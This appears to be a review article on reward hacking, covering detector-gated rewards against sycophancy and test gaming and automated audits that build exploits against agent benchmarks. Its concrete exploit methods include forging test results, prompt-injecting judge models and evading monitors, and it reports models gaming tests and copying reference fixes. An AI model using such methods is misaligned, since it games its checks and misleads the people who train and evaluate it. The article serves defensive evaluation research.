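Beigi and colleagues collected 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all with scores above 0.85. The reward model scored the two groups almost the same, with averages of 0.91 for the genuine answers and 0.89 for the exploits. The detector's averages were 0.82 and 0.19. With γ = 2, the formula gives an average genuine answer 0.91 × 0.82² = 0.61 and an average exploit 0.89 × 0.19² = 0.03. GPT-4, judging from the text alone, separated the groups less clearly, with a gap of 0.44 compared with the detector's 0.63. The detector had an advantage in this comparison because it had trained on exploits of this kind.

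The averages also make the detector look more reliable than it is. Its AUC on Llama-2-7B was between 0.79 and 0.84, depending on the task, but it would be close to 1 if most genuine answers were near 0.82 and most exploits near 0.19. So a fair number of genuine answers probably get low values of A, and the gate takes away most of their reward.

The formula has a more basic problem when the raw reward is negative. Suppose an honest answer with A = 0.82 and an exploit with A = 0.19 both have R = −2. The honest answer's gated reward is −2 × 0.82² = −1.34, and the exploit's is −2 × 0.19² = −0.07. The gate shrinks the exploit's negative score towards zero, so the target system learns to prefer answers that the detector rates as very likely to be exploits.

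This could easily happen in practice. The loss used to train reward models depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding a constant to every score leaves the reward model's rankings unchanged. But it changes the gated reward, and can change which of two answers comes out ahead. The average scores of 0.91 and 0.89 are consistent with Beigi and colleagues having rescaled the reward to lie between 0 and 1, where the formula works properly. Anyone starting from raw scores has to rescale them before applying the gate, or instead subtract a penalty that grows as A falls, which works for both positive and negative scores.

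Cutting an exploit's reward doesn't necessarily discourage it, even when rewards are positive. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked this out in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* for a common training algorithm that generates several answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If one answer out of four is an exploit and the other three are honest failures with a reward of 0, any positive reward puts the exploit above the average, so training still makes it more likely.

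| Reward the exploit receives | Exploit's reward minus group average | Effect on the exploit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (not caught) | +0.75 | Strongly encouraged |
| 0.3 (partial discount) | +0.225 | Still encouraged |
| 0 (same as failure) | 0 | Neither |
| −1 (below failure) | −0.75 | Strongly discouraged |

In their coding experiments, Li and colleagues had a reliable check that was too resource-intensive to run on every answer. When they chose carefully which answers to check and gave caught exploits a lower reward than failed answers, exploits fell close to zero. When caught exploits received the same reward as failed answers, choosing carefully worked no better than choosing at random.

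ARA's gate can produce either outcome, depending on how confident the detector is. A mediocre honest answer with R = 0.3 and A = 0.82 keeps 0.20, while the exploit with A = 0.19 keeps only 0.03. But if the same exploit had A = 0.7, it would keep 0.44 and still be the better choice for the target system. A higher γ helps with exploits the detector only half suspects, which may be one reason code gaming needed a harsher gate.

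### Results for sycophancy, length and code

Beigi and colleagues tested three behaviours. For sycophancy, they measured whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. For length, they compared the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) with ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference text. For code gaming, they had GPT-4 classify whether a program solved the problem or exploited the tests the model could see, and they used hidden tests to measure how many problems the model really solved. The table shows the results on Llama-2-7B, averaged over three runs.

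| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Length (tokens) | ROUGE-L | Code gaming | Problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 36.2% | 41.3 | 148 | 21.4 | 4.2% | 28.5% |
| RLHF without a drift penalty | 72.4% | 76.8 | 347 | 23.1 | 61.3% | 34.2% |
| RLHF with a drift penalty | 58.3% | 68.2 | 268 | 22.8 | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| InfoRM | 47.2% | 62.1 | 208 | 23.2 | 39.8% | 33.1% |
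| ARA | 38.4% | 77.2 | 162 | 24.1 | 19.6% | 35.8% |

InfoRM is a reward model designed to filter out information irrelevant to the task. It was the best of the rival methods at reducing sycophancy and code gaming, but it lost much of the gain in helpfulness. ARA kept that gain and brought sycophancy and length almost back to their starting levels. It was less successful with code, where its gaming rate of 19.6% was far below 61.3% but still nearly five times the starting model's.

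The later version compares ARA with Adv-RM, which retrains the reward model on answers that two reward models disagree about. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rate of code gaming was 56.9% with ordinary training, 36.4% with Adv-RM and 18.4% with ARA. Beigi and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, and Bukharin and colleagues had developed Adv-RM for general chat answers rather than for programs that tamper with tests. The comparison is reasonable evidence that a detector adds something to a hardened reward model on this task, but it doesn't establish which approach is better in general.

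Beigi and colleagues conclude from the coding results that suppressing exploits redirects training towards real problem-solving. The results support only a weak version of this claim. Compared with RLHF without a drift penalty, ARA lowered the gaming rate by 42 percentage points but raised the share of problems solved by only 1.6 points. So most of the programs that no longer game the metric must fail without gaming it, unless the programs that gamed it were also passing the hidden tests. Replacing gaming with ordinary failure still helps anyone who relies on the score, but it isn't a gain in ability.

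The hidden tests are the most convincing part of the evaluation, because they don't rely on a language model to judge the answers. Length and ROUGE-L don't either. For the sycophancy results, GPT-4 compares answers with a known correct one, which is fairly easy. The gaming rate depends most on GPT-4, and if the target system learned to disguise its exploits from the detector, some might get past GPT-4 too.

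Beigi and colleagues also recorded when the reward model's score and actual quality diverge in unprotected training. The score kept rising throughout, while quality peaked and then fell. The two diverged after about 1,000 training steps for code, 3,500 for length and 4,000 for sycophancy. In a separate plot of the exploits, all three behaviours started to increase at around step 1,500, and code gaming levelled off at about 59% near step 4,000. The researchers suggest that models first learn to do the task and then discover exploits at a characteristic phase of training. That may be right, but all the runs started from the same model, and shared training settings could also explain the similar timing.

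Someone defending against an unknown exploit would also be able to tune fewer settings, such as the gate's exponent and the detector's size, which differ between tasks. A detector with 25 million parameters was enough for length, while sycophancy needed 35 million and code gaming 50 million. However, training on all three behaviours at once gave nearly the same results as training on each separately (39.2% sycophancy, 165 tokens and 21.4% code gaming), so the method doesn't need a specialised detector for each exploit.

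### Transfer between domains

A detector is much more useful if it catches exploits it never trained on. Beigi and colleagues tested this kind of generalisation for both attack and defence. In the attack tests, they trained a model to exploit one domain and measured all three behaviours.

| Trained to exploit | Sycophancy | Length bias | Code gaming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 36.2% | 8.1% | 4.2% |
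| Sycophancy | 72.4% | 35.2% | 28.3% |
| Length | 41.8% | 52.3% | 22.6% |
| Code | 58.7% | 31.4% | 61.3% |
| All three | 68.9% | 78.1% | 59.7% |

A model that had learned to game programming tests became much more likely to agree with users who were wrong, although its training never rewarded this. Beigi and colleagues say training on all three domains produces more hacking than training on any single one, but in their table this holds only for length. The rates of 72.4% and 61.3% are also identical to those for RLHF without a drift penalty, so these rows may come from ordinary training on a flawed reward rather than from an attacker with a bonus for evasion. If so, the finding is more worrying, because the behaviour can spread without anyone building an attacker.

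*Countdown-Code* (2026) provides independent evidence that gaming generalises, though only between programming tasks. It trained models on a small task that is easy to game and then tested them on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rate of exploit-like solutions rose from 0.03 before training to 0.38 afterwards. The models used a different kind of exploit on HumanEval from the one they had learned, so they hadn't just memorised a trick. Part of the increase may come from an earlier step, in which the models imitated synthetic examples. The result also doesn't show that gaming makes the larger jump from code to flattery.

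Detection transferred less evenly. The table gives the AUC for each combination.

| Detector trained on | Sycophancy | Length bias | Code gaming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Length | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Code | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.84 |

Sycophancy and length bias produce similar activations in the reward model, and a detector for one works reasonably well on the other. Code gaming produces different activations, and detectors for sycophancy or length bias are only slightly better than guessing at identifying it.

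The attack results don't follow this pattern. Learning to exploit length raised sycophancy by only 5.6 percentage points, although the two look alike to the detector. Learning to exploit code raised it by 22.5 points, although the detector for code barely recognises sycophancy. A tendency to cheat can therefore spread to forms of cheating that the detector misses, and similar activations are a poor guide to where it will spread.

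When Beigi and colleagues used these detectors in RLHF, the protection transferred better than the AUCs would suggest. The sycophancy detector reduced code gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%, despite an AUC of just 0.58. It may have caught the exploits that mattered most, or the gate may have weakened the general pressure to raise R, since it shrinks almost every reward. The drift penalty, which involves no detection, reduced code gaming to 48.5%. Testing a gate that returns random values would help distinguish the two explanations.

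### Training against a frozen detector

The detector can respond to the attacker during the contest, but not to the target system during RLHF. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) makes the general objection that a reward model combined with a monitor is a new reward, which is still imperfect and which the target system still maximises. In ARA the target system has an even stronger incentive to score well with the detector than the attacker had, because γ is 2 or 3, whereas the attacker's λ was 0.5.

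*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) gives this objection some empirical support. The study used several kinds of detector to penalise exploits while training a small language model, and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. A detector's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked during training. Artificial detectors that made random mistakes did better than real ones of similar or higher accuracy, because random mistakes contain no pattern a model could learn to exploit. These results suggest that ARA's AUC of 0.82 is a poor guide to how well its detector keeps working during RLHF.

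Some of the detectors that Wong and colleagues tested read the activations of the model being trained, and training changed those activations until the detectors no longer worked. ARA avoids this failure because its detector reads the activations of the reward model, which doesn't change during RLHF. The model being trained can evade that detector only by writing different text. But Wong and colleagues also tested language models that judged the text alone, and the model being trained learned to evade those as well. They also found that a penalty proportional to the detector's score suppressed exploits more effectively than dropping flagged answers, but taught more evasion. ARA's gate is much closer to a proportional penalty than to dropping flagged answers.

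Other results favour a fixed detector. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained language models to be less harmful, using a detector that reads a frozen copy of the model from before training. At the same level of usefulness, these models produced less harmful output than models trained with detectors that were kept updated. As in ARA, training can't alter the activations the detector reads. Fel and colleagues also found that refitting a simple detector after training usually made the unwanted behaviour detectable again, even when the original detector had deteriorated. But harmfulness may be easier to detect than gaming, because a model can have a clear internal representation of a harmful request, whereas exploits take many forms.

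An alternative is to keep training the detector during RLHF. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) does this with a discriminator that learns to tell a model's output from human demonstrations and adapts as the model changes. The demonstrations serve as its standard, but a detector in ARA that kept learning would have to rely on the score S to label the target system's new answers. Any error in those labels would feed back into the reward.

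In Beigi and colleagues' runs, the reward and actual quality stayed much closer together than in unprotected training, so evasion didn't become dominant before training ended. Part of the remaining 19.6% of code gaming could still be evasion. Measuring the detector's AUC on the target system's final answers, or training a new attacker against the frozen detector, would show how much.

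## Searching the grading code of agent benchmarks

The program that grades an AI agent is usually ordinary code, so an attacker can read it and look for places where the result depends on something the agent controls, such as a file, a test report or text that the grader runs as a program. Attackers of reward models have to work largely by trial and error, because nobody can tell from a neural network's parameters which bad answers it will overrate.

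An answer that fools a reward model leaves the model unchanged, but an agent often works in the same software environment that later grades it, so its exploit can change the grading. Such an exploit may have nothing to do with what the task asks, in which case an agent can use it to pass every task in a benchmark.

Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, automated this search in May 2026 with a tool called BenchJack. It guides a coding agent (an AI agent that reads and writes software) through an audit of a benchmark's code. They used Anthropic's Claude Code as the coding agent in their experiments.

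### From source code to a working exploit

During its search, BenchJack is a verifier-aware attacker because its coding agent reads all the grading code. But the exploit it builds is allowed to use only what a model could see and do during a normal evaluation.

In the first stage, the coding agent finds the command that starts an evaluation, the scoring functions, the task definitions and the environment in which the evaluated agent works. It then marks every point where data from the evaluated agent reaches the grader. It also lists all the tasks, so that later findings can include the names of the tasks they affect.

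In the second stage, the coding agent checks for eight classes of flaw and decides whether each is present, absent or uncertain, citing lines of code as evidence. It records every flaw with a severity rating and the affected tasks. Simple search tools speed this up, for example by listing every place where the grader runs a string of text as code. They are much less useful for finding errors of logic, such as a grader that awards a pass when it has found no test results, so the coding agent also has to read the code.

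In the third stage, the coding agent builds an exploit and runs it. The exploit must start the benchmark through its official entry point, the same command an honest evaluator would use. It must use the benchmark's standard agent software, or a minimal agent if there is none, and it can't alter the benchmark beforehand. A script can replace the language model and send prepared replies, so no model attempts the tasks. The coding agent then looks at the tasks where the exploit failed, improves the exploit and runs it again.

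Wang and colleagues chose this design because a score is easier to verify than a claimed flaw. The design also makes the reference judgement simpler than it is for reward models. If the same prepared reply passes 500 different tasks, nobody needs a judge to decide whether it solved them. It is less obvious whether the exploit obeyed the rules, and the coding agent checks that itself.

### Eight classes of flaw

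Wang and colleagues derived the eight classes from earlier incidents of reward hacking. The examples in the table describe the benchmarks before any repair.

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent's changes can affect the grading | SkillsBench runs its tests with tools that the agent could have replaced |
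| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers | NetArena's public code includes 5,000 questions with their answers |
| Remote code execution | The grader runs text from the agent as a program | AgentBench does this with answers to database tasks |
| Prompt injection | A language model acts as judge, and the agent's answer can contain instructions to it | WebArena puts the answer into the judge's prompt without marking where it begins and ends |
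| Weak string matching | The grader accepts text that only resembles a correct answer | WebArena often accepts any answer that contains the expected word |
| Gaps in the evaluation logic | Some route through the grader skips the real check | MLE-bench doesn't count a crash during scoring as a failure |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader relies on a report that the agent could have produced | FrontierSWE reads the final score from a file that the agent can write to |
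| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task doesn't require | AgentBench gives the program that handles database tasks control over other software on the host computer |

SWE-bench has a simple flaw of this kind. Its evaluator applies the agent's changes to a copy of the software, runs the tests on that copy and reads the reported results. Before running the tests, it restores the known test files but leaves any new files in place. A submission can therefore include a new file that the testing program loads automatically and that changes every reported failure to a pass. This works even if the tests are good, because the evaluator relies on a report that the submission can alter. A nine-line file is enough to exploit the flaw on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

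Wang and colleagues classify this flaw as trusting untrusted output in one part of the paper and as an isolation failure in another. Both descriptions fit, so counts of flaws by class are approximate.

Models have exploited some of these flaws without an auditor's help. The coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 had a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. According to Wang and colleagues, it copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the official fixes in the software project's history.

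Wang and colleagues also turned the classes into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for people who design benchmarks. One of the easiest checks is to run an agent that returns only empty answers. If it scores above zero on a task, that task's evaluation logic has a gap.

### The audit of ten benchmarks

BenchJack produced a working exploit for each of the ten benchmarks, which cover programming, web browsing, desktop computing, command-line work and network management. The exploits passed every task on six benchmarks and between 90% and 99% of tasks on three others, without solving any. On SkillsBench, the exploit failed on nine tasks because their software environments did not load. On AgentBench, which combines several unrelated kinds of task, the exploit passed only 300 of 903 tasks, all of them database tasks.

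Two of these results need qualification. BenchJack's instructions forbid the exploit from downloading files to cheat, yet the MLE-bench exploit downloads public competition data and reconstructs the hidden answers from it. On WebArena, the script that replaced the agent's language model also answered in place of the judge model, and for some tasks a substitute website displayed the content the grader was looking for. A real agent couldn't do either, so the perfect score on WebArena is less convincing than the one on SWE-bench Verified. However, the exploit also obtained the reference answers from files that the agent's browser could open, which would probably be enough to pass the 335 of 812 tasks that WebArena scores only by comparing text.

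BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws in total. The exploits confirm the flaws they use, but the coding agent's other findings may include false alarms.

The total number of flaws is a poor measure of how easy a benchmark is to exploit, because most flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark. In a benchmark of 500 tasks, 50 flaws that each affect one task would expose at most 10% of the score, while a single flaw in how the benchmark collects test results could expose all of it. Isolation failures were fairly rare in the audit, but one could open every task to the same exploit. Remote code execution and gaps in evaluation logic were more common, but many needed a separate exploit for each task. Isolation failure and trusting untrusted output were each a main cause on four of the ten benchmarks. Prompt injection and excessive permissions weren't the main cause on any, although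 excessive permissions often made other flaws worse.

Flaws in single tasks matter more to agents that work honestly. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) searched 168 benchmarks for problems such as undocumented software requirements and incomplete instructions. Leaving out the faulty tasks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed how models ranked. On balance, these faults had made agents look worse than they were, so fixing only the flaws that attackers exploit would leave substantial error in the scores.

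An exploit rate also depends on how well the attacker searched. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an earlier audit by the same group, in which the exploit passed 73% of tasks on the desktop benchmark OSWorld. A month later, BenchJack passed all 369 tasks. OSWorld probably hadn't become weaker in the meantime, so the first figure must have understated how exploitable it was.

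The Berkeley researchers did not test whether models use these exploits during ordinary evaluations, and they acknowledge that some might be hard for a model to devise. Devising them may be easier for a model that already knows the grading code. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a model might know it, because benchmark code is often public and can end up in training data. More capable models can also use shortcuts that earlier ones couldn't, so *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) recommends repeating audits whenever the evaluated agents change.

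### Attacking the repaired benchmarks

To test whether the flaws could be fixed, Wang and colleagues at Berkeley gave each exploit and the list of flaws to a second coding agent, which changed the benchmark's code. When they ran the original exploits again, the success rate fell to nearly zero on almost every benchmark. They then had BenchJack audit each repaired benchmark and build a new exploit.

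| Benchmark | Tasks passed by the first exploit | Tasks passed by a new exploit after one repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierSWE | 17 of 17 (100%) | 17 of 17 (100%) |
| MLE-bench | 74 of 75 (99%) | 74 of 75 (99%) |
| Terminal-Bench | 241 of 241 (100%) | 228 of 241 (95%) |
| SkillsBench | 79 of 88 (90%) | 79 of 88 (90%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 of 500 (100%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| NetArena | 5,000 of 5,030 (99%) | 3,487 of 5,030 (69%) |
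| SWE-bench Pro | 731 of 731 (100%) | 171 of 731 (23%) |
| AgentBench | 300 of 903 (33%) | 135 of 903 (15%) |
| OSWorld | 369 of 369 (100%) | 29 of 369 (8%) |
| WebArena | 812 of 812 (100%) | 52 of 812 (6%) |

On six benchmarks, the new exploit still passed more than two thirds of the tasks. If the researchers had rerun only the old exploits, they would have concluded that nearly all the repairs had worked.

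Many of the repairs blocked one form of an exploit but left its cause in place. For SWE-bench Verified, the repair agent banned submissions that add certain configuration files. The new exploit put its code into ordinary source files, which an agent must be allowed to change to fix bugs. For SkillsBench, the repair agent deleted suspicious files only if they were below a certain size, to avoid removing large files that might be legitimate. The new exploit used larger files.

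The repaired Terminal-Bench grader put secret random markers around the test output and counted only the text between them, which prevented the agent from inserting false results elsewhere. But the agent still had administrator rights in the environment where the tests would run. It replaced the program that runs the test script with one that printed false results between the genuine markers.

The AgentBench figures are misleading in a different way. The first exploit passed only database tasks, while the new one passed only tasks that involve operating a computer. The weakness behind the new exploit was almost certainly there originally, because those tasks had always run their checks inside the agent's own environment. If so, at least 435 of the 903 tasks (48%) were exploitable from the start, and the first audit found only 300 of them.

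### Three rounds on four benchmarks

Wang and colleagues continued to repair and attack SWE-bench Pro, AgentBench, OSWorld and WebArena. After three rounds, the exploit rate was below 10% on all four, and BenchJack could no longer exploit any task on OSWorld or WebArena, which had both been below 10% since the first repair. The paper's abstract says the rate fell from near 100%, which is true of three of the benchmarks, but AgentBench started at 33%.

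Wang and colleagues attribute the success to better initial design, such as stronger isolation and more predictable scoring. That is plausible, but they chose these four benchmarks because the first repair had worked well on them, so the experiment can't independently show that good design makes repairs succeed. SWE-bench Pro also fits this explanation poorly, since the first audit had rated its lack of isolation as critical.

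A falling exploit rate can also mean that the benchmark now rejects honest work. Some OSWorld tasks are impossible, and the correct response is to say so. The original grader passed any agent that ended by declaring failure, so an agent could pass these tasks without looking at them. The repaired grader required at least three other actions first, which an agent could satisfy by waiting three times. But an honest agent that immediately recognised a task as impossible would now fail. Another OSWorld repair gave an automatic score of zero on any task whose expected answer came from the machine the agent controls. This stops exploits on those tasks, but it also stops honest agents from passing them. Unlike the loop by Zhong and colleagues, BenchJack's cycle has no solver to detect when a repair rejects honest work.

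The attacker and the repair agent both ran on Claude Code. If Claude Code tends to overlook some kind of flaw, the repair agent may leave it in place and the attacker may miss it, so the exploit rate can fall to zero while the flaw remains. "Unhackable" here means that this attacker found no more exploits.

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how much BenchJack overlooks. The researchers collected agent runs on three benchmarks and had people identify the exploits in them, many of which were chains that combined several flaws. On the same tasks and with the same model, BenchJack found 23% to 94% of the complete chains, depending on the benchmark, while the researchers' own tool found 77% to 100%. The researchers had an interest in their tool doing better, although one of them, Dawn Song, also worked on BenchJack. BenchJack is designed to find one exploit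 that works on as many tasks as possible, which may explain why it sometimes misses others.

### Why isolation has to be part of the design

When the agent and the grader share an environment, a repair usually adds another check inside that environment. An agent with enough control can alter the check, the program that runs it or the file that records its result. FrontierSWE's repair agent tried to find a copy of the Python interpreter that the agent being tested hadn't tampered with, but one place it searched was a backup that the tested agent had made. Wang and colleagues conclude that the best predictor of whether a repair holds is whether the grader's data comes from outside the agent's environment. In Buntz's article, Wang adds that traditional software development had an explicit stage for system design, which many agent benchmarks skip.

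The comparison supporting this is weaker than it looks. The repairs to SWE-bench Pro moved the program that interprets test results out of the agent's environment and cut off network access. Wang and colleagues credit this kind of change for the difference between 23% there and 80% on SWE-bench Verified. But SWE-bench Verified contains only Python projects, while 465 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro use other languages, which the new exploit wasn't designed for. It passed 171 of the 266 Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, or 64%. The isolation was also incomplete, because the interpreting program still read a test report produced in an environment that ran the agent's code.

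Houlamy and colleagues separate the two completely in a framework called SplitBench. It copies the agent's finished work into a fresh environment and runs it on the test inputs. A separate program holds the expected answers and checks the outputs against them. Suppose a function should return "ace" for a certain input. Code that takes over the test environment can report any output, but it can't pass by reporting that the test passed. It has to report "ace", and the expected answer never enters its environment.

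They converted 180 of 202 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE, another programming benchmark, at a median cost of about $10 per task. The new graders gave the same result as the old ones on 98.7% of agents' attempts. So researchers can isolate a grader after a benchmark has been published, but they have to rebuild the grading rather than add checks to it.

The old graders accepted 230 of 429 prepared attacks and the new ones accepted none. The new graders' result is weak evidence, because the conversion required them to reject those attacks. In a harder test, attackers could read all the grading code but not the expected answers, and SplitBench rejected 75% of their completed attempts. Most of the attempts it accepted exploited weak tests that the tasks already had, which the conversion moved to a safer place but didn't make stricter.

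Some newer benchmarks include protections from the beginning. *sudo L7* (2026), which tests coding agents on the work of senior engineers, supplies the scoring criteria only after the agent has finished. It also takes the grade directly from the grader's output, whereas FrontierSWE took it from a file the agent could modify.

Zheng and colleagues found that running the grader in a separate environment removes most of the exposure in four of the seven categories they examined. They also describe two exploits that succeeded against isolated graders. In one, an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Its submission included a setting that switched off part of the checking, and the grader applied it. In the other, an agent had to work out which records in a telecom dataset referred to the same entity. It found the task's hidden answers in a public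 repository, used them to produce its submission, and passed all ten tests. Another agent that used only the data provided received the same score.

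## Repairing a verifier and attacking it again

Benchmark maintainers usually repair a verifier after catching someone exploiting it. After catching exploits on Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks for AI agents, its maintainers introduced new rules in 2026. Their *leaderboard integrity update* requires a record of the agent's actions for every passing run and scores exploits as zero. They also modified 26 tasks for version 2.1, some of them to make exploits harder.

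Zhong and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and the company Fewshot, wanted to make such repairs in advance and without a person writing each one. Their June 2026 paper describes a loop of three language-model agents: an attacker, a repair agent and a solver, which BenchJack's repair cycle lacked. In October, Zeng and colleagues, including several members of the first group, published a revised loop that also moves the grading out of the agent's environment.

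### One round of the loop

At the start of each round, the attacker gets the task instruction and is told to pass the verifier without doing the task. It has up to three attempts. After a failed attempt, a language model summarises what went wrong so that the attacker can try something else. If all three attempts fail, the loop stops and labels the task "robust".

If an attempt succeeds, the repair agent receives the verifier's source code and a record of the attempt. It can edit the test scripts and the files that build the agent's environment, but it can't change the task instruction or the reference solution (a correct solution supplied with the task). It can also report that the attacker actually solved the task, in which case the verifier stays as it is.

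The solver then attempts the task honestly. If the repaired verifier rejects its work, the loop discards the repair, and the repair agent tries again in the next round with a record of the failure. Zhong and colleagues allowed 10 rounds per task. Before the first round, they gave the solver up to four attempts at the unrepaired task and excluded any task it never passed, because its failure on such a task would not show whether the repair was at fault.

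The attacker and repair agent both ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. To measure the results, the researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro and, on one benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 as blind attackers. Both are stronger models that had taken no part in the loop. For a fresh attack, the researchers only told the model to exploit the task. For a hinted attack, they also described an exploit already reported publicly.

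### A repair that blocked honest work

In KernelBench, an agent has to write a faster version of a computation for a graphics processor. The verifier compares the new program's output with that of a reference program and measures how much faster the new program runs. Zhong and colleagues ran the loop on 100 KernelBench tasks, which all use the same verifier. To save time, they ran the reference solution after each repair instead of using a language model as the solver, and kept the repair if the solution passed.

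Agents normally submit custom code for the graphics processor through load_inline, a function that compiles the code when the program runs. The task instructions show this method, but the reference solution never uses it. One repair disabled a Python feature that lets a program inspect the code that called it, because exploits had used it to reach into the verifier. But load_inline also needs the feature to find the source file it should compile. The repair therefore blocked the standard way of solving the task, while the reference solution kept passing.

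The table shows results for one task, multiplying square matrices. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote all the submissions, and each figure is the share that the verifier accepted.

| Version of the verifier | Hinted attacks | Fresh attacks | Honest solutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| After round 11 | 0% | 0% | 94% |
| After the final round | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Final version with two repairs relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% |

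The verifier from the final round rejected every exploit only because it rejected all solutions, including valid ones. In round 11, the repair agent had found this problem on its own by testing the verifier on a made-up solution that used `load_inline`. The solution failed, so the agent narrowed the repair. The problem returned two rounds later because the agent had copied the broad version of the repair from other tasks.

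Even in round 11, the verifier accepted only 22% of honest solutions by Claude Opus 4.7. A second repair ran each timed trial in a new thread, which broke programs that set up their own connection to NVIDIA's mathematics library, as Opus's programs tended to do. Testing with a single solver, even a language model, might not have revealed this problem if that solver always wrote programs in Gemini's style.

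After the loop ended, Zhong and colleagues gave a repair agent the final verifier and one legitimate solution that the verifier wrongly rejected. They asked the agent for the smallest change that would let the solution pass. This one step relaxed both faulty repairs. The paper's main KernelBench result, a fall from 62% to 0% for known exploits, is for the relaxed verifier.

The paper's claim that relaxing the repairs left the attack success rate unchanged is true from round 8 onwards, but not at round 5. There, relaxing them raised the success rate of Gemini's hinted attacks from 5% to 41% and that of its fresh attacks from 0% to 61%. At that stage, the repairs that blocked honest work also blocked most of the exploits.

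### Reading the verifier and sharing repairs

One of the two things Zhong and colleagues added to the basic loop is verifier access, which lets the loop's attacker read the verifier's source code. The attackers used for measurement can't read it. With access, a weaker attacker can target particular checks instead of guessing what they are, and it found at least one exploit that attackers without access never did. The researchers withdraw access after the eighth round so that the last rounds test the verifier against the kind of attacker they expect in practice.

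The other is a shared pool of repairs. A repair agent that fixes code common to many tasks can add the change to the pool, and repair agents on other tasks can copy it. When new repairs arrive, a task's next round imports them instead of running an attack. A task can't import repairs two rounds in a row, because it could otherwise keep doing so without an attacker ever testing them. On KernelBench, the pool collected 171 changes from 45 tasks. The final verifier for the matrix task contained changes from 13 other tasks and none of its own. Mistakes can also spread through the pool, which is how the faulty repair returned after round 11.

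The next table shows what each addition contributed, again using Gemini 3.1 Pro and reporting the share of attempts accepted. For Terminal-Bench, the first row pools the unrepaired runs from three experiments, so its figures differ slightly from the main results.

| Loop | KernelBench, hinted | KernelBench, fresh | Terminal-Bench, hinted | Terminal-Bench, fresh | Terminal-Bench, honest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
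| No repair | 62% | 76% | 51.6% | 42.3% | 79.2% |
| Neither addition | 52% | 20% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Pool only | 6% | 0% | 56.2% | 22.3% | 77.0% |
| Verifier access only | 2% | 0% | 45.9% | 24.0% | 72.6% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 39.5% | 16.9% | 64.8% |

On KernelBench, either addition alone was enough for nearly all of the improvement. With neither, the attacker stopped finding new attacks and the task was marked robust at round 2, although 52% of hinted attacks still succeeded.

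On Terminal-Bench, verifier access was what reduced known exploits. The pool without it seems to have made them more successful. When a language model acting as judge removed honest solutions from the count, the success rate of hinted attacks rose from 42.9% to 50.7%, which is unlikely to be chance. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a blind attacker never tried exploits of this type, so no repair addressed them, while the extra scripts added by other repairs gave such exploits more to take over. That fits the figures, but they didn't test it separately. (Their text gives 56.2% as the rate before repair, but their table shows that it is the rate after repair with the pool alone.)

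The last column shows the price. The better a configuration was at stopping known exploits on Terminal-Bench, the more honest solutions it rejected.

### Why Terminal-Bench was harder to repair

In the main experiment on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, the loop lowered the success rate of known exploits only from 50% to 39%. The success rate of fresh attacks fell further, from 39% to 17%. Before the repairs, at least one of eight known exploits worked on each task. Afterwards, at least one still worked on 87% of tasks.

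Part of the difference from KernelBench comes from how the benchmarks are built. All KernelBench tasks use one verifier, so running the loop on 100 tasks amounted to searching the same program 100 times. Each Terminal-Bench task has its own tests, so the pool could carry over only repairs to the setup code that the tasks share.

The known exploits also differed between the two benchmarks. Human researchers devised the eight for Terminal-Bench, all of which take over something the grading script relies on, such as the program that runs the tests. In the June design, the tests ran in the same environment the agent had just been using. This weakness also defeated many of BenchJack's repairs. The KernelBench list included exploits that AI systems had found during training, which are probably closer to what the loop's own attacker would try. Zhong and colleagues say their repairs work much better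 against agents' attacks than against people's, which would also explain why fresh attacks on Terminal-Bench fell more than hinted ones.

The KernelBench test was also easier because no attacker could respond to a repair. The attackers wrote their submissions once, and the researchers scored the same submissions against every version of the verifier. This is fair for blind attackers, which get no feedback and so would have written the same thing each time.

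Some Terminal-Bench tasks can't be fixed by changing the verifier. One asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. From inside the task's environment, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion.

The repairs also lowered the share of honest attempts that passed on Terminal-Bench from 76% to 65%, even though a language model served as the solver. One task is to debug a program that fits a statistical model. To catch agents that faked a successful fit, the repair agent added a test that compared the program's intermediate calculations with a reference. The test also rejected honest solutions that added a standard penalty for overly complex models, because the penalty changes those calculations. The solver couldn't prevent this, because one successful attempt shows only that one honest approach still passes.

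### Grading in a separate sandbox

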